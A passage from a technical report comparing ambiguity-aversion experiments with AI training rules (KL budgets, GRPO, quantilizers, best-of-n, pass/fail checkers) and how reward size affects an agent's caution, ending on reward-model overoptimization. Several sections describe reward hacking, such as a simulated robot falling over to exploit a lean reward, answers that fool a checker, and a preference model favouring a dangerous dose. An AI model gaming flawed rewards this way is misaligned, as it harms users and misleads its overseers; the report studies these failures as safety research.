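Under maxmin, the figures in the first row would hold for every prize. The fixed-θ predictions are hard to believe, because they imply that the median Dutch respondent would give up a bet on a color of their choice for a known 9% chance of the same €150. The predicted fall would be smaller if people value each further euro less, but €150 is too small a sum for most households for this to matter much.

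The formula also needs changing for the 23% of Dutch and 36% of American respondents who preferred unknown odds. Baillon and colleagues give them a negative θ, which models them as imagining a helper instead of an opponent. If that θ stayed fixed, larger prizes would strengthen their preference for unknown odds and widen the differences within the population.

Economists in Ethiopia tested the effect of stakes by doubling them. At Addis Ababa University, 83 students considered bets with a top prize of 120 birr, roughly a fifth to a quarter of a typical participant's monthly spending, and another 62 considered the same bets with every amount doubled. Each bet depended on the number of a ball drawn from an urn of eight. In one urn each number appeared once, while in the other some numbers might be missing and others repeated. The students chose between each bet and a range of sure payments.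 The economists measured ambiguity aversion by how much less the students would accept in place of bets on the second urn than in place of bets on the first.

When the stakes were doubled, the students were clearly more ambiguity averse about likely gains. They were slightly more ambiguity seeking about unlikely gains, though this difference was only marginally significant. Their average ambiguity aversion across all probabilities did not change significantly. The pattern was reversed for losses, with more ambiguity aversion when a loss was unlikely and more ambiguity seeking when it was likely.

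Neither formula predicts this. An ambiguity-averse person with a fixed θ should have become warier of both likely and unlikely gains, and a person with a fixed set of beliefs should not have changed at all. Instead, when the odds were vague and more was at stake, the students seem to have paid less attention to differences between intermediate probabilities. But the answers were noisy, and the economists left out 32 students whose choices implied they preferred worse chances to better ones.

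In *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion*, Baillon and Placido (2019) kept the prize at €30 and varied the chance of winning it, so they didn't need to know how people value money. Under expected utility, doubling every chance of winning has the same effect on utility as doubling the stakes. Suppose an urn holds ten yellow and green balls in unknown proportions and ten balls of other colors. Removing the other colors doubles the chance of drawing yellow, whatever the proportions are. If all twenty balls stay in the urn and one of the other colors has five balls, making it a winning color too raises the chance of winning by exactly 25 percentage points.

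Under both theories, adding 25 points raises the matching probability by 25 points. Doubling the chance doubles the matching probability if someone follows maxmin, but less than doubles it if they are ambiguity averse with a fixed θ, because doubt has a larger effect at higher stakes.

Among the 70 people whose answers Baillon and Placido analyzed, matching probabilities more than doubled on average when the chances doubled. Adding 25 points to the chances raised matching probabilities by about 28 points. On both measures, people became less ambiguity averse as their prospects improved. The effects were small, and people's tendency to misjudge known probabilities could explain part of them. But a fixed θ predicts the opposite of the doubling result.

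The individual results are more varied. Of the 29 people who were ambiguity averse overall, 11 became less averse on both measures, 4 fit the maxmin pattern, and 3 fit the pattern of a fixed θ. The rest showed other combinations. When ambiguity aversion is weak, a fixed θ and maxmin predict almost the same answers, so some of these labels may be wrong. Still, few of these people can have grown much more doubtful as the stakes rose.

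Maxmin also fits experimental data poorly. Chambers, Echenique and Saito (2016), in *Testing theories of financial decision making*, examined how 129 people divided tokens between bets on colored balls and concluded that maxmin could not account for their choices. They call the finding preliminary. The relative payoffs of the bets also changed from one question to the next, so the failure may have nothing to do with scale.

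### How small these stakes are

Dean and Neligh paid each student for one question drawn at random from 200, so a correct answer was worth about 1 cent on average at 5 points and 19 cents at 95. The stakes rose nineteenfold but stayed small, so the results may be weak evidence of how people make decisions worth thousands of dollars.

If the log-odds of a correct answer kept growing at the rate the students showed between 5 and 95 points, they would reach 99% accuracy only when the prize was about 280,000 times the smallest one. The smallest prize was a 5% chance of $40, worth $2, so this would be more than half a million dollars for counting 100 balls. Almost anyone would count them for far less, and a few of the students did. As the prize rises, people probably switch from glancing to counting at some point, and their accuracy then jumps. An experiment that stops below that point would miss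 the jump and underestimate how much people respond to stakes.

The ambiguity experiments have a similar weakness. With the American median θ, doubling a $15 prize would lower the matching probability only from 47% to 44%, and a comparison of two groups of about 60 people could easily miss that change. A hundredfold increase would be a much better test, because the matching probability would fall to 3% under a fixed θ but stay at 47% under maxmin. Experimenters could afford this more easily where prices are low, as in Ethiopia, where a prize worth about €20 in local purchasing power was a serious sum to a student.

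Large losses are harder to study. In the attention tasks, participants earned nothing for a wrong answer but lost nothing either, and the Ethiopian students lost only money that the experimenters had given them. No one faced a loss like Act's in the running example, let alone a ruinous one. People may well behave differently when they could lose their home over a mistake, and experimenters can't ethically put them in that position.

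## Rules whose caution does not depend on the size of rewards

Designers can make an AI agent's caution independent of the size of its rewards. They can cap its divergence from the default instead of penalizing that divergence, divide its rewards by how much those rewards vary, or let it use only the ranking of its options. Under any of these rules, the agent in the running example Acts equally often at every k, just as a person with a fixed capacity for attention would be no more accurate for a large prize than for a small one. These rules don't necessarily make the agent cautious, because their settings determine how often it Acts, and under one common setting it Acts almost every time.

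### A limit instead of a price

A KL budget B is a fixed upper limit on divergence from the default policy π0. The agent maximizes k·E_π[r] over all policies with KL(π‖π0) ≤ B. Changing the stakes k doesn't change which policies meet the limit or how they rank by mean reward, so the agent's choice doesn't depend on k.

It is also possible to work out which KL penalty would lead to the same choice. As Gottwald and Braun and Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, show, the best policy within a budget is the KL-regularized one, with τ set so that the divergence comes to exactly B. Since only the ratio k/τ matters, a given B corresponds to a single value of it. Call it λ_B. Then

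τ = k/λ_B

and the implied penalty rises in proportion to the stakes, much as Maenhout's θ rises with the utility at stake.

With a budget of 0.1 nats, the agent Acts about 8% of the time. Its log-odds of Acting are 2.16 above the default's, so 1.7k/τ = 2.16, which gives a τ of 0.79 at k = 1 and 7.9 at k = 10. It suffers a loss in 0.8% of decisions at every k. The average amount lost therefore grows only in proportion to the stakes, rising fivefold between k = 1 and k = 5, compared with 94-fold under a fixed penalty of 1.

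The budget has this effect only if it is below 4.6 nats, which is the divergence of an agent that always Acts. Any larger budget lets the agent Act every time.

### Averaging over many decisions

A budget protects less when it limits only the average divergence, as Gottwald and Braun's does. With a mean budget of 0.1 nats, the agent that handles invoices diverges by 4.5 nats on each large invoice, where payoffs are five times the usual size, and by less than 0.06 nats on each ordinary one.

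| Budget of 0.1 nats | Ordinary invoices paid at once | Large invoices paid at once |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 1 invoice in 100 is large | 5.8% | 98.9% |
| Average, 1 invoice in 1,000 is large | 7.9% | 99.8% |
| Separate limit for each invoice | 8.0% | 8.0% |

If every invoice became ten times as large, none of these figures would change. Under an average budget, the agent's caution therefore doesn't depend on the general level of rewards, but the agent still abandons the default on the decisions that matter most. This problem gets slightly worse when those decisions are rarer, because rare decisions barely affect the average. To get the same restraint on every invoice, a company would have to set a limit for each one.

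### How budgets entered machine learning

Designers adopted limits on divergence mostly for stability and convenience. In 2010 Jan Peters, Katharina Mülling and Yasemin Altün introduced relative entropy policy search, which improves a robot's policy in steps. Each step maximizes reward subject to a limit on divergence from the behavior that produced the latest data. The algorithm uses this limit to compute the penalty on divergence.

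Because the reference point moves with each step, the agent can still end up far from where it began. With a limit of 0.1 nats per step, the agent in the running example goes from Acting 1% of the time to 8%, then 23%, 43%, 65% and 85%, and after seven steps it always Acts. Higher stakes don't speed this up.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the idea to language models with a target for total divergence from the starting model. They had found that runs with the same penalty but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the results hard to compare. So in some experiments they let a controller adjust the penalty during training:

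e = (KL − target)/target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

new τ = old τ · (1 + 0.1·e)

The controller raises the penalty coefficient when the model has drifted further from its starting point than the target, and lowers it when the model is closer. If every reward suddenly grew tenfold, the model would start to drift, and the controller would raise the coefficient until it was also ten times as high. Each adjustment changes the coefficient by at most 2%, so this would take at least 117 adjustments, during which the model could drift further than its designers intended. The style-training runs in "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" had about 2,000 batches, so with one adjustment per batch the delay would last about 6% of a run.

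A controller can also overcorrect. In one test in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a model trained with an adaptive penalty first moved far from its starting point. The penalty then grew until it dominated the reward, and the model's reward began to fall midway through training.

Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled the reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's replies. Multiplying the raw scores by ten would therefore have had no effect on training, even with a constant penalty. But they used one scale for all prompts, so the model still moved further from its default on prompts where scores varied widely than on prompts where they varied little.

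In robotics, the size of rewards was the explicit reason for the change. The soft actor-critic algorithm gives an agent the kind of bonus for random behavior that Eysenbach and Levine studied, with randomness measured by entropy. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) point out that someone has to match the weight of this bonus to the scale of the rewards, and that a poorly chosen weight can ruin performance.

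They replaced the weight with a target for entropy. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, the algorithm adjusts the weight α by reducing

J(α) = E[ −α·( ln π(a|s) + target ) ]

The slope of J is the agent's entropy minus the target, so α falls when the agent is more random than intended and rises when it is less random. With n possible actions, divergence from a uniform default is ln n minus entropy, so an entropy target is also a KL budget. The target applies to average entropy over the states the agent visits, so the agent can act almost at random where its choice matters little and almost deterministically where it matters a lot. This suits a robot learning to walk, but it leaves the same gap as in the invoice example.

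A designer can set the penalty separately for each case. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does this for a method that trains language models directly on pairs of replies, one of which people preferred. For each pair, its procedure estimates how the model would behave under a slightly higher or lower penalty and picks a value accordingly. This adds little computation because the estimate reuses quantities that the training method already computes. The procedure does not tie the penalty to the stakes, but a designer who had an estimate of the stakes could use it to set the penalty.

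### Dividing rewards by their spread

Many developers now train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, the model writes a group of replies and each receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get each reply's advantage:

A_i = ( r_i − mean ) / standard deviation

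Suppose two of ten replies to a math problem are correct, and a correct reply earns 1. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so correct replies get an advantage of 2 and wrong ones get −0.5. If a correct reply earned 10 instead, the mean would be 2 and the standard deviation 4, so the advantages would be the same.

GRPO weighs advantages against a KL penalty with coefficient β. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that for large groups, dividing rewards by their standard deviation σ has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and changing the coefficient from β to β·σ. Multiplying all rewards by k also multiplies σ by k, so the effective penalty grows in proportion to the rewards. Unlike an average KL budget, GRPO treats a prompt with large rewards like one with small rewards, because it computes σ for each prompt.

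They also find that GRPO's penalty isn't quite the usual one. Once training has settled, it acts like the divergence with the two policies swapped, KL(π0‖π), and for large groups the policy satisfies

π(a) · [ 1 − ( r(a) − E_π[r] )/(β·σ) ] = π0(a)

Suppose Act always gives a reward equal to its mean, 1.7k. Under GRPO, the agent then Acts 51% of the time at every k if β = 1, and 99.8% if β = 0.04, which was the preset value in a popular training library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote. GRPO removes the influence of stakes, but at β = 0.04 it also removes nearly all influence of the default.

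An option's risk also affects the agent's behavior, unlike in the original formula. If Act gives a reward of 3 or −10 as usual, the variation in reward increases σ and therefore the effective penalty. At β = 0.04, the agent then Acts 91% of the time.

In a group of two, the advantages depend only on which reply scored higher. The better reply gets 1 and the worse one −1, whether they differ by a hundredth of a point or by a thousand points. In the running example, Act beats Hold nine times in ten, and it would still do so if the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, even though Act's mean reward would fall to −97.3. At β = 0.04, Vojnovic and Yun's formula for groups of two gives a 95% chance of Act in both cases. An agent trained this way doesn't respond to increases in the size of prizes or losses.

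Dividing by the standard deviation also creates differences between prompts that are unrelated to their importance. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, study pass/fail rewards, such as whether an answer is correct. If the model passes a prompt with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), and GRPO in effect maximizes 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p. This multiplies the reward term by 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. The KL term isn't multiplied by this factor, so the default's pull relative to the reward is about a fifth as strong at a pass rate of 1% or 99% as at 50%.

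In practice this weakening is intermittent. At a pass rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight replies contain no correct answer. All the rewards in such a group are equal, so every advantage is zero and only the penalty affects the model.

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant from Zichen Liu and colleagues, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, partly because the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Vojnovic and Yun show that the reward term then becomes the ordinary one, apart from a factor of 1 − 1/G for groups of G replies. Caution therefore depends on the stakes again, as the following figures for β = 1 and large groups show.

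| k | Chance of Act with the division | Chance of Act without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 43% |
| 5 | 51% | 88% |
| 10 | 51% | 94% |

This difference arises only with a KL penalty. Many training runs have none, and in those the ideal policy is the same at every k, with or without the division, because the agent has nothing to weigh its reward against.

Some developers subtract the penalty from each reply's reward before GRPO normalizes the group. The standard deviation then divides both the reward and the penalty, so the division no longer changes the balance between them. For a single prompt, the best policy again depends on k/τ exactly as in the original formula. A developer who uses GRPO this way would therefore be wrong to assume that the size of rewards makes no difference.

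Yao and colleagues advise against this placement for another reason: it distorts the objective GRPO otherwise optimizes, and they observed training collapse with it. Their method adds the penalty after the division and penalizes each word of a reply for the divergence of the words that follow it. With that order, too, caution does not depend on the size of the rewards.

### Using only the ranking

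The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop, ignores the size of rewards by design. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and might cause a crash because nobody told it not to. A quantilizer would instead pick at random among the better things that an ordinary trader might do.

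A quantilizer ranks the options by reward, takes the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the default's probability, and chooses among these in their default proportions. In the running example with q = 0.1, the best tenth contains all of Act's 1% and 9 percentage points of Hold, so the agent Acts 10% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by k doesn't change the ranking, so this probability is the same at every k.

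Taylor's main result limits the harm from anything the reward leaves out. Write Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. It never exceeds π0(a)/q, since the quantilizer either drops an option or divides its default probability by q, with only part of the option at the cutoff included. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all options gives

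Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π0(a)·c(a)

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the default's, even if nobody knows what the cost is or which options incur it. If the default's expected cost is low, the expected cost of a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at most ten times that.

A KL budget gives much weaker protection against rare disasters than the quantilizer does. Suppose the default picks some catastrophic option once in a billion decisions, and the reward wrongly ranks it first. The quantilizer picks it once in a hundred million. An agent with a budget of 0.1 nats can pick it nearly 0.7% of the time, almost seven million times as often as the default. This is possible because the budget limits the average log-ratio between the agent's probabilities and the default's, but not the ratio for any single option.

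LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build, but best-of-n sampling, a common technique, satisfies the same bound. It draws n replies from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Because it can only return a reply that is among the n, no reply becomes more than n times as likely as under the default. Like the quantilizer, it uses only the ranking, so with n = 10 the agent in the running example Acts 9.6% of the time at every k.

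Balasundaram and Rameshwar connect best-of-n to KL budgets. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the default never exceeds ln n. Under simplifying assumptions about the model and the reward, they prove that the two methods become nearly the same per word for very long replies, provided n grows exponentially with reply length. For short replies the methods can differ considerably, as in the case of the one-in-a-billion disaster.

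### When the harm grows with the stakes

The quantilizer's behavior doesn't depend on k, but the bound on its expected cost does. If every cost grows k-fold, so do the default's expected cost and the bound. In the running example, the default loses an average of 0.01k per decision to bad outcomes, and the quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses 0.1k. The ratio stays at ten as k grows, but at k = 100 the quantilizer loses an average of 10 per decision.

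A company that can't afford to lose more than a fixed amount has to raise q as the stakes rise. To keep the average loss at 0.1, it needs q = 0.1k.

| k | q needed | Chance of Act | Average loss from bad outcomes | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5% | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.17 |

At k = 10 the agent follows its default, and above that even the default loses more than the company can afford. The last column also shows that the company gains nothing from the larger opportunities, because Act becomes rarer exactly as fast as it becomes more valuable.

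How fast q must rise depends on how the hidden costs scale. If they grow only in proportion to √k, then q = 0.1·√k is enough, and the agent doesn't reach its default until k = 100. If they don't grow at all, q can stay at 0.1.

Not everyone should want a fixed cap on harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates another of Taylor's guarantees. If hidden costs average at most L per decision under the default, the quantilizer's true mean reward is at least E_Q[r] − L/q. If every payoff and cost is multiplied by k, this bound becomes k·(E_Q[r] − L/q), which is highest at the same q whatever k is. So someone who wants the best guaranteed average and can absorb the losses has no reason to change q, but someone whom a single large loss could bankrupt does.

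A large decision can also consist of many small ones. If an agent quantilizes ten successive decisions separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the default. If the harms of the separate steps add up, the expected total is still at most ten times the default's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* relies on an assumption of this kind to extend quantilizers to sequences of decisions, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy. But the bound on each step offers little protection if the danger comes from the combination of steps, as when a series of harmless-looking transfers empties an account.

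### What these rules give up

An agent that ignores the size of rewards does so even when the rewards are correct. The table compares the rules at k = 10. In the middle column, Act succeeds 90% of the time, as stated, and is worth 17. In the last column, it succeeds only 70% of the time and is worth −9, but the agent still assumes 90%.

| Rule at k = 10 | Mean reward if the rewards are right | Mean reward if the odds are wrong |
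|---|---|---|
| Default policy | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| KL budget of 0.1 nats | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Best of 10 | 1.6 | −0.9 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.7 | −0.9 |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 17.0 | −9.0 |
| Fixed penalty, τ = 1 | 17.0 | −9.0 |

The agent with the KL budget gives up 92% of the available gain at every k. The loss is 1.6 per decision at ordinary stakes and 15.6 at ten times the stakes. GRPO gives up almost nothing only because its usual penalty is so weak that it offers almost no protection. With β = 5, it would Act about 6% of the time and give up as much as the others.

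GRPO has a different drawback, which is that developers can't use larger rewards to mark some questions as more important. A developer who wants a model to try harder on medical questions than on trivia might award ten times as many points for a correct medical answer, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the factor of ten. The developer would have to convey the importance some other way, for example by including more medical questions in training.

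A quantilizer gives up less when the default already includes more good options. Carey notes in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that a quantilizer beats plain imitation only if some fairly common actions are substantially better than average. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues consider a boat-racing game in which an agent can score more by circling for bonuses than by finishing the race. They guess that a quantilizer would sacrifice only about 20% of the points and would choose among many ways of winning the race. In the running example, the sacrifice is 90% because the good option is rare.

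Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a reward that could be exploited. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner maximized that reward by falling over. The quantilizers imitated the best-scoring fraction q of human demonstrations. In all three tasks they did better on the true goal than agents trained to maximize the flawed reward. But they clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than it on the other two.

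One of those two was a pinball game, the only task covered by the theory's guarantee. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated the ideal rule, and a smaller q left them fewer examples to learn from. The guarantee also assumes that hidden features of an action can only make it worse. If they can make it better or worse without limit, Carey proves that imitating the default is the only strategy with any guarantee.

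## Reward size and reward error in language-model training

In language-model training, a reward often isn't proportional to the value of the outcome, although this report has so far assumed that a reward of 3 means an outcome worth three times as much as a reward of 1. Scores learned from human preferences measure how much people agree, and automatic checkers usually give every correct answer the same reward. Larger rewards still weaken the pull toward the default policy, whatever they measure. If the rewards are also wrong, the harm can grow much faster than the stakes.

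### What a preference score measures

Developers usually build a reward model from comparisons. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns a score for each reply that fits their choices. The standard recipe, as Lambert explains, is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply i to reply j depends only on the gap between their scores:

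P(i preferred to j) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)) )

Solving for the gap gives

r_i − r_j = ln( P / (1 − P) )

The reward gap is therefore the log-odds that raters prefer one reply. A gap of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer it, and a gap of 3 means that 95% do. The formula has no term for how much the difference between the replies matters.

Suppose people ask a chatbot how much of a medicine to take. Some replies contain a spelling mistake, which nearly every rater notices and dislikes. Others give a dangerous dose, but most raters don't know the right dose, so only a small majority prefers the safe reply.

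| Flaw in the worse reply | Raters who prefer the better reply | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| A spelling mistake | 99% | 4.6 |
| A dangerous dose | 60% | 0.4 |

If the scores for the two flaws are additive, a well-spelled reply with the dangerous dose scores 4.2 more than a misspelled reply with the safe one. A KL-regularized model with τ = 1 that is equally likely to give either reply before training will give the dangerous one 98.5% of the time afterward.

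A developer who tried to fix this by multiplying all rewards on medical prompts by ten, because those prompts are important, would make it worse. The gap of 4.2 would become 42, and the model would give the dangerous reply practically every time. Scaling up Bradley–Terry scores has the same effect as pretending that the raters agreed more than they did. With the same even default and τ = 1, a model trained on a 60% majority picks the majority's choice 60% of the time, but 98% of the time if all the scores are multiplied by ten.

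Agreement does reveal importance if all raters share the same values and make random slips that become rarer as the difference in value grows. Enough comparisons then determine the values up to an added constant. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) makes this point and explains why it fails when raters' values differ. Each comparison comes from an unlabeled rater, who may supply only one, so nobody can estimate separate rewards for separate groups.

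For example, suppose that nine in ten users prefer reply A by 0.5 units of utility, and the rest prefer reply B by 20 units because A would injure them. If each user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, A wins about 56% of comparisons and gets the higher score, although B is better by 1.55 units on average. A user who prefers B by 20 units almost always chooses it, but so does a user who prefers it by 5 units, so their choices count about equally.

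### Asking how much it matters

Several recent papers try to add the missing information. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticizes the usual training loss for treating all pairs alike, however much the two replies differ in quality. That difference varies a good deal in role-playing dialogue, the paper's main example. With one rater per pair, a narrow win and an overwhelming one produce the same label, so the reward model can learn to distinguish them only from many similar pairs.

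*ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models on preference strength, which it measures partly by how much annotators agree. Larger rankings, which carry more information about strength, gave better results. But agreement was misleading in the medicine example, so a stronger signal of agreement would teach the model more precisely that raters care about spelling.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can reliably find the model people like best from comparisons alone. One candidate model might fix a factual error on one prompt, while another improves the style on a different prompt. Comparisons show that each change is an improvement, but not which improvement is larger. Whitfill and Slocum therefore collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for a better reply. Models fine-tuned with this data prioritized the improvements that mattered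 more, and they scored higher on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard than models trained only on comparisons.

This helps when raters can recognize the better reply. It would not help much in the medicine example, since someone who can't tell which dose is safe doesn't know which reply to value more. It also brings back the original problem with stakes, because rewards that measure importance are larger on important prompts, and a model with a fixed τ moves furthest from its default on those prompts. Comparisons don't show the model the stakes, which is bad for setting priorities but keeps its caution from eroding as the stakes rise.

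### Pass-or-fail rewards

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks each answer and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A passing answer earns 1 whether the problem is a trivial sum or a calculation for a bridge. As Fan notes, the KL-regularized objective stays the same and only the source of the reward changes.

The formula for the optimal policy becomes very simple. If the default passes with probability A, the trained model's pass rate P satisfies

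ln( P/(1 − P) ) = ln( A/(1 − A) ) + k/τ

If the default model passes 20% of the time, the trained model passes 40% of the time at k/τ = 1 and 97% at k/τ = 5. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that developers choose a target pass rate and work backwards to the penalty, because a pass rate is much easier to interpret. For a target of 90%, the formula gives τ = 0.28k. The penalty would then grow in proportion to the reward, so the model's behavior would not depend on the reward's size.

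Very large rewards are less dangerous with pass/fail scores than with graded ones. As k/τ grows, the policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the default with all failing answers removed. Passing answers keep their default proportions relative to each other because they earn the same reward, and no other policy that gives only passing answers diverges less from the default.

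The same property limits the damage from a faulty checker, at least for an ideal learner. Suppose the default gives a right answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer that fools the checker 2% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, so right answers stay ten times as common as fooling ones. As the reward is scaled up, fooling answers rise from 2% of the total toward a limit of about 9%, while wrong answers of all kinds, including these, fall from 80% toward the same limit. With a graded reward, a fooling answer could score higher than every right answer and eventually replace them.

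Real training can go worse than this. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a noisy checker as a process over time. Without a KL penalty, the share of bad answers goes to zero if the checker's verdicts are informative on balance, and to one if they are misleading. Any positive penalty produces a stable mixture of good and bad answers. But with a misleading checker, the share of bad answers can get arbitrarily close to one as the penalty shrinks, so a tiny penalty offers little protection.

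### The ratio of reward to penalty

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the common complaint that reinforcement learning makes models repeat a few answers. They find that the variety of a model's answers depends less on the direction of the KL divergence, which many researchers had blamed for the repetition, than on the strength of the KL penalty and the scale of the rewards relative to the default's probabilities.

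The optimal policy multiplies each reply's default probability by the exponential of its reward divided by τ, the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose two replies are equally likely under the default and have rewards of 0.90 and 0.91. At τ = 0.1, the better one becomes 1.1 times as likely as the other. At τ = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues use as an example of a low penalty, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Keeping τ at 0.1 and multiplying the rewards by a hundred has the same effect. A difference of 0.01 may well be noise in the reward model, so the trained model can almost stop giving a good reply because of that noise.

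Equal rewards cause the opposite trouble. If two correct answers both earn 1 and the default gives one of them a hundred times as often, it will still do so after ideal training at any k. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), the conference version of the paper, describes a remedy that raises the reward of good answers the default rarely gives. Two answers a and b end up equally likely when

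r(b) − r(a) = τ · ln( π0(a)/π0(b) )

so the rarer answer needs a bonus of 4.6τ. This improved diversity without loss of quality both in language models and in models that design molecules. The bonus depends on τ, though, so it suits only one scale of reward. If someone later doubled every reward, bonuses included, the rare answer would become a hundred times as likely as the common one.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under a KL penalty, every option keeps a probability above zero if the default gives it one. The paper describes this as preventing mode collapse, which seems to contradict the discussion above. In the running example at k = 10, however, the chance of Hold is about four in a million, which is consistent with the theorem but would look like collapse to anyone using the agent.

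*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that the policy chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards. The replies worth 0.90 and 0.91 would then appear 49.7% and 50.3% of the time. Doubling both rewards would change these percentages only if a KL penalty were also present.

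An ideal learner with a pass-or-fail reward should keep its answers varied, but real language models can't represent every distribution. Dymetman gives a small example with five answers, three of them correct. One policy is 93% correct and spreads its correct answers much as the default does. Another is 98% correct but gives a single answer 88% of the time. If a model can only choose between these two, the objective favors the varied policy when k/τ is below about 16 and the repetitive one above that. At τ = 0.1, doubling the reward for a correct answer is enough to switch the preference to the repetitive policy.

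### Training without a penalty

Dymetman cites two groups, one led by Zichen Liu and the other by Qiying Yu, who argued in 2025 that the KL term is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. Without the KL term, all policies that always pass score the same, so a model that has memorized one correct answer does as well as one that can produce all of them, and nothing in the objective favors the answers people would have given.

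Experiments suggest that the penalty gives some protection but also limits improvement. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a test of mathematical reasoning, raising the coefficient to 0.04 delayed the collapse of GRPO training but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. *ARMOR* (2026) examined the onset of over-optimization, using the best model found so far as the reference. At ordinary strengths, the penalty did not stop the decline. The model gave up useful lines of reasoning because KL divergence hardly penalizes abandoning things the reference does well. At a coefficient of 1, the penalty discouraged good changes as much as bad ones.

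These tests use tasks with checkable answers, where the reward is mostly right. The case for a penalty is stronger when the reward can be badly wrong.

### How harm grows when the reward is wrong

Return to the running example, and suppose that Act loses 10 half the time instead of one time in ten. Its true mean is 1.5 − 5 = −3.5, but the designers don't know this, and the agent still receives a reward of 1.7 for it. The expected harm per decision is

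k × 3.5 × (chance of Act)

| k | Chance of Act | Expected harm | Harm if the chance had stayed at 5.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 23% | 1.6 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 62% | 6.5 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 98% | 17 | 0.92 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 35 | 1.8 |

The harm grows more than ninetyfold from k = 1 to k = 5, as losses did when the rewards were correct, but this time no larger gain offsets it.

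Differentiating the logarithm of the harm shows where it grows fastest. When stakes rise by 1%, harm rises by roughly

1 + (k/τ) · 1.7 · (1 − π(Act)) percent

This is 2.6% at k = 1, 3.6% at k = 2 and 1.2% at k = 5. Harm grows in proportion to the stakes again only when the agent has almost no caution left.

The calculation applies to an agent whose reward is an amount of money, and to a model whose developers multiply the reward on important tasks. It doesn't apply in the same way to a chatbot with a Bradley–Terry reward. If the medicine becomes ten times as dangerous but the raters remain just as divided, the reward gap is still 0.4 and the chatbot makes the same mistake equally often, so harm grows only tenfold.

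If Act's reward had been too low, the same growth would have produced an unexpected gain. But such errors tend not to cancel out over many decisions, because an agent with many options tends to choose the ones with the highest rewards, and an option is more likely to be among them if its reward is too high. The errors that affect the agent's behavior are therefore mostly in the harmful direction.

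### Optimizing harder against a flawed reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, the "gold" rewards, as the truth. They had this model label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold reward changed.

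The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted the gold reward gained by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning with

R_bon(d) = d·( α − β·d )

R_RL(d) = d·( α − β·ln d )

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The first formula was a real prediction: they chose it from data up to about 6 nats, and it held when they extended the experiment to 10. Larger reward models and more comparisons put off the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

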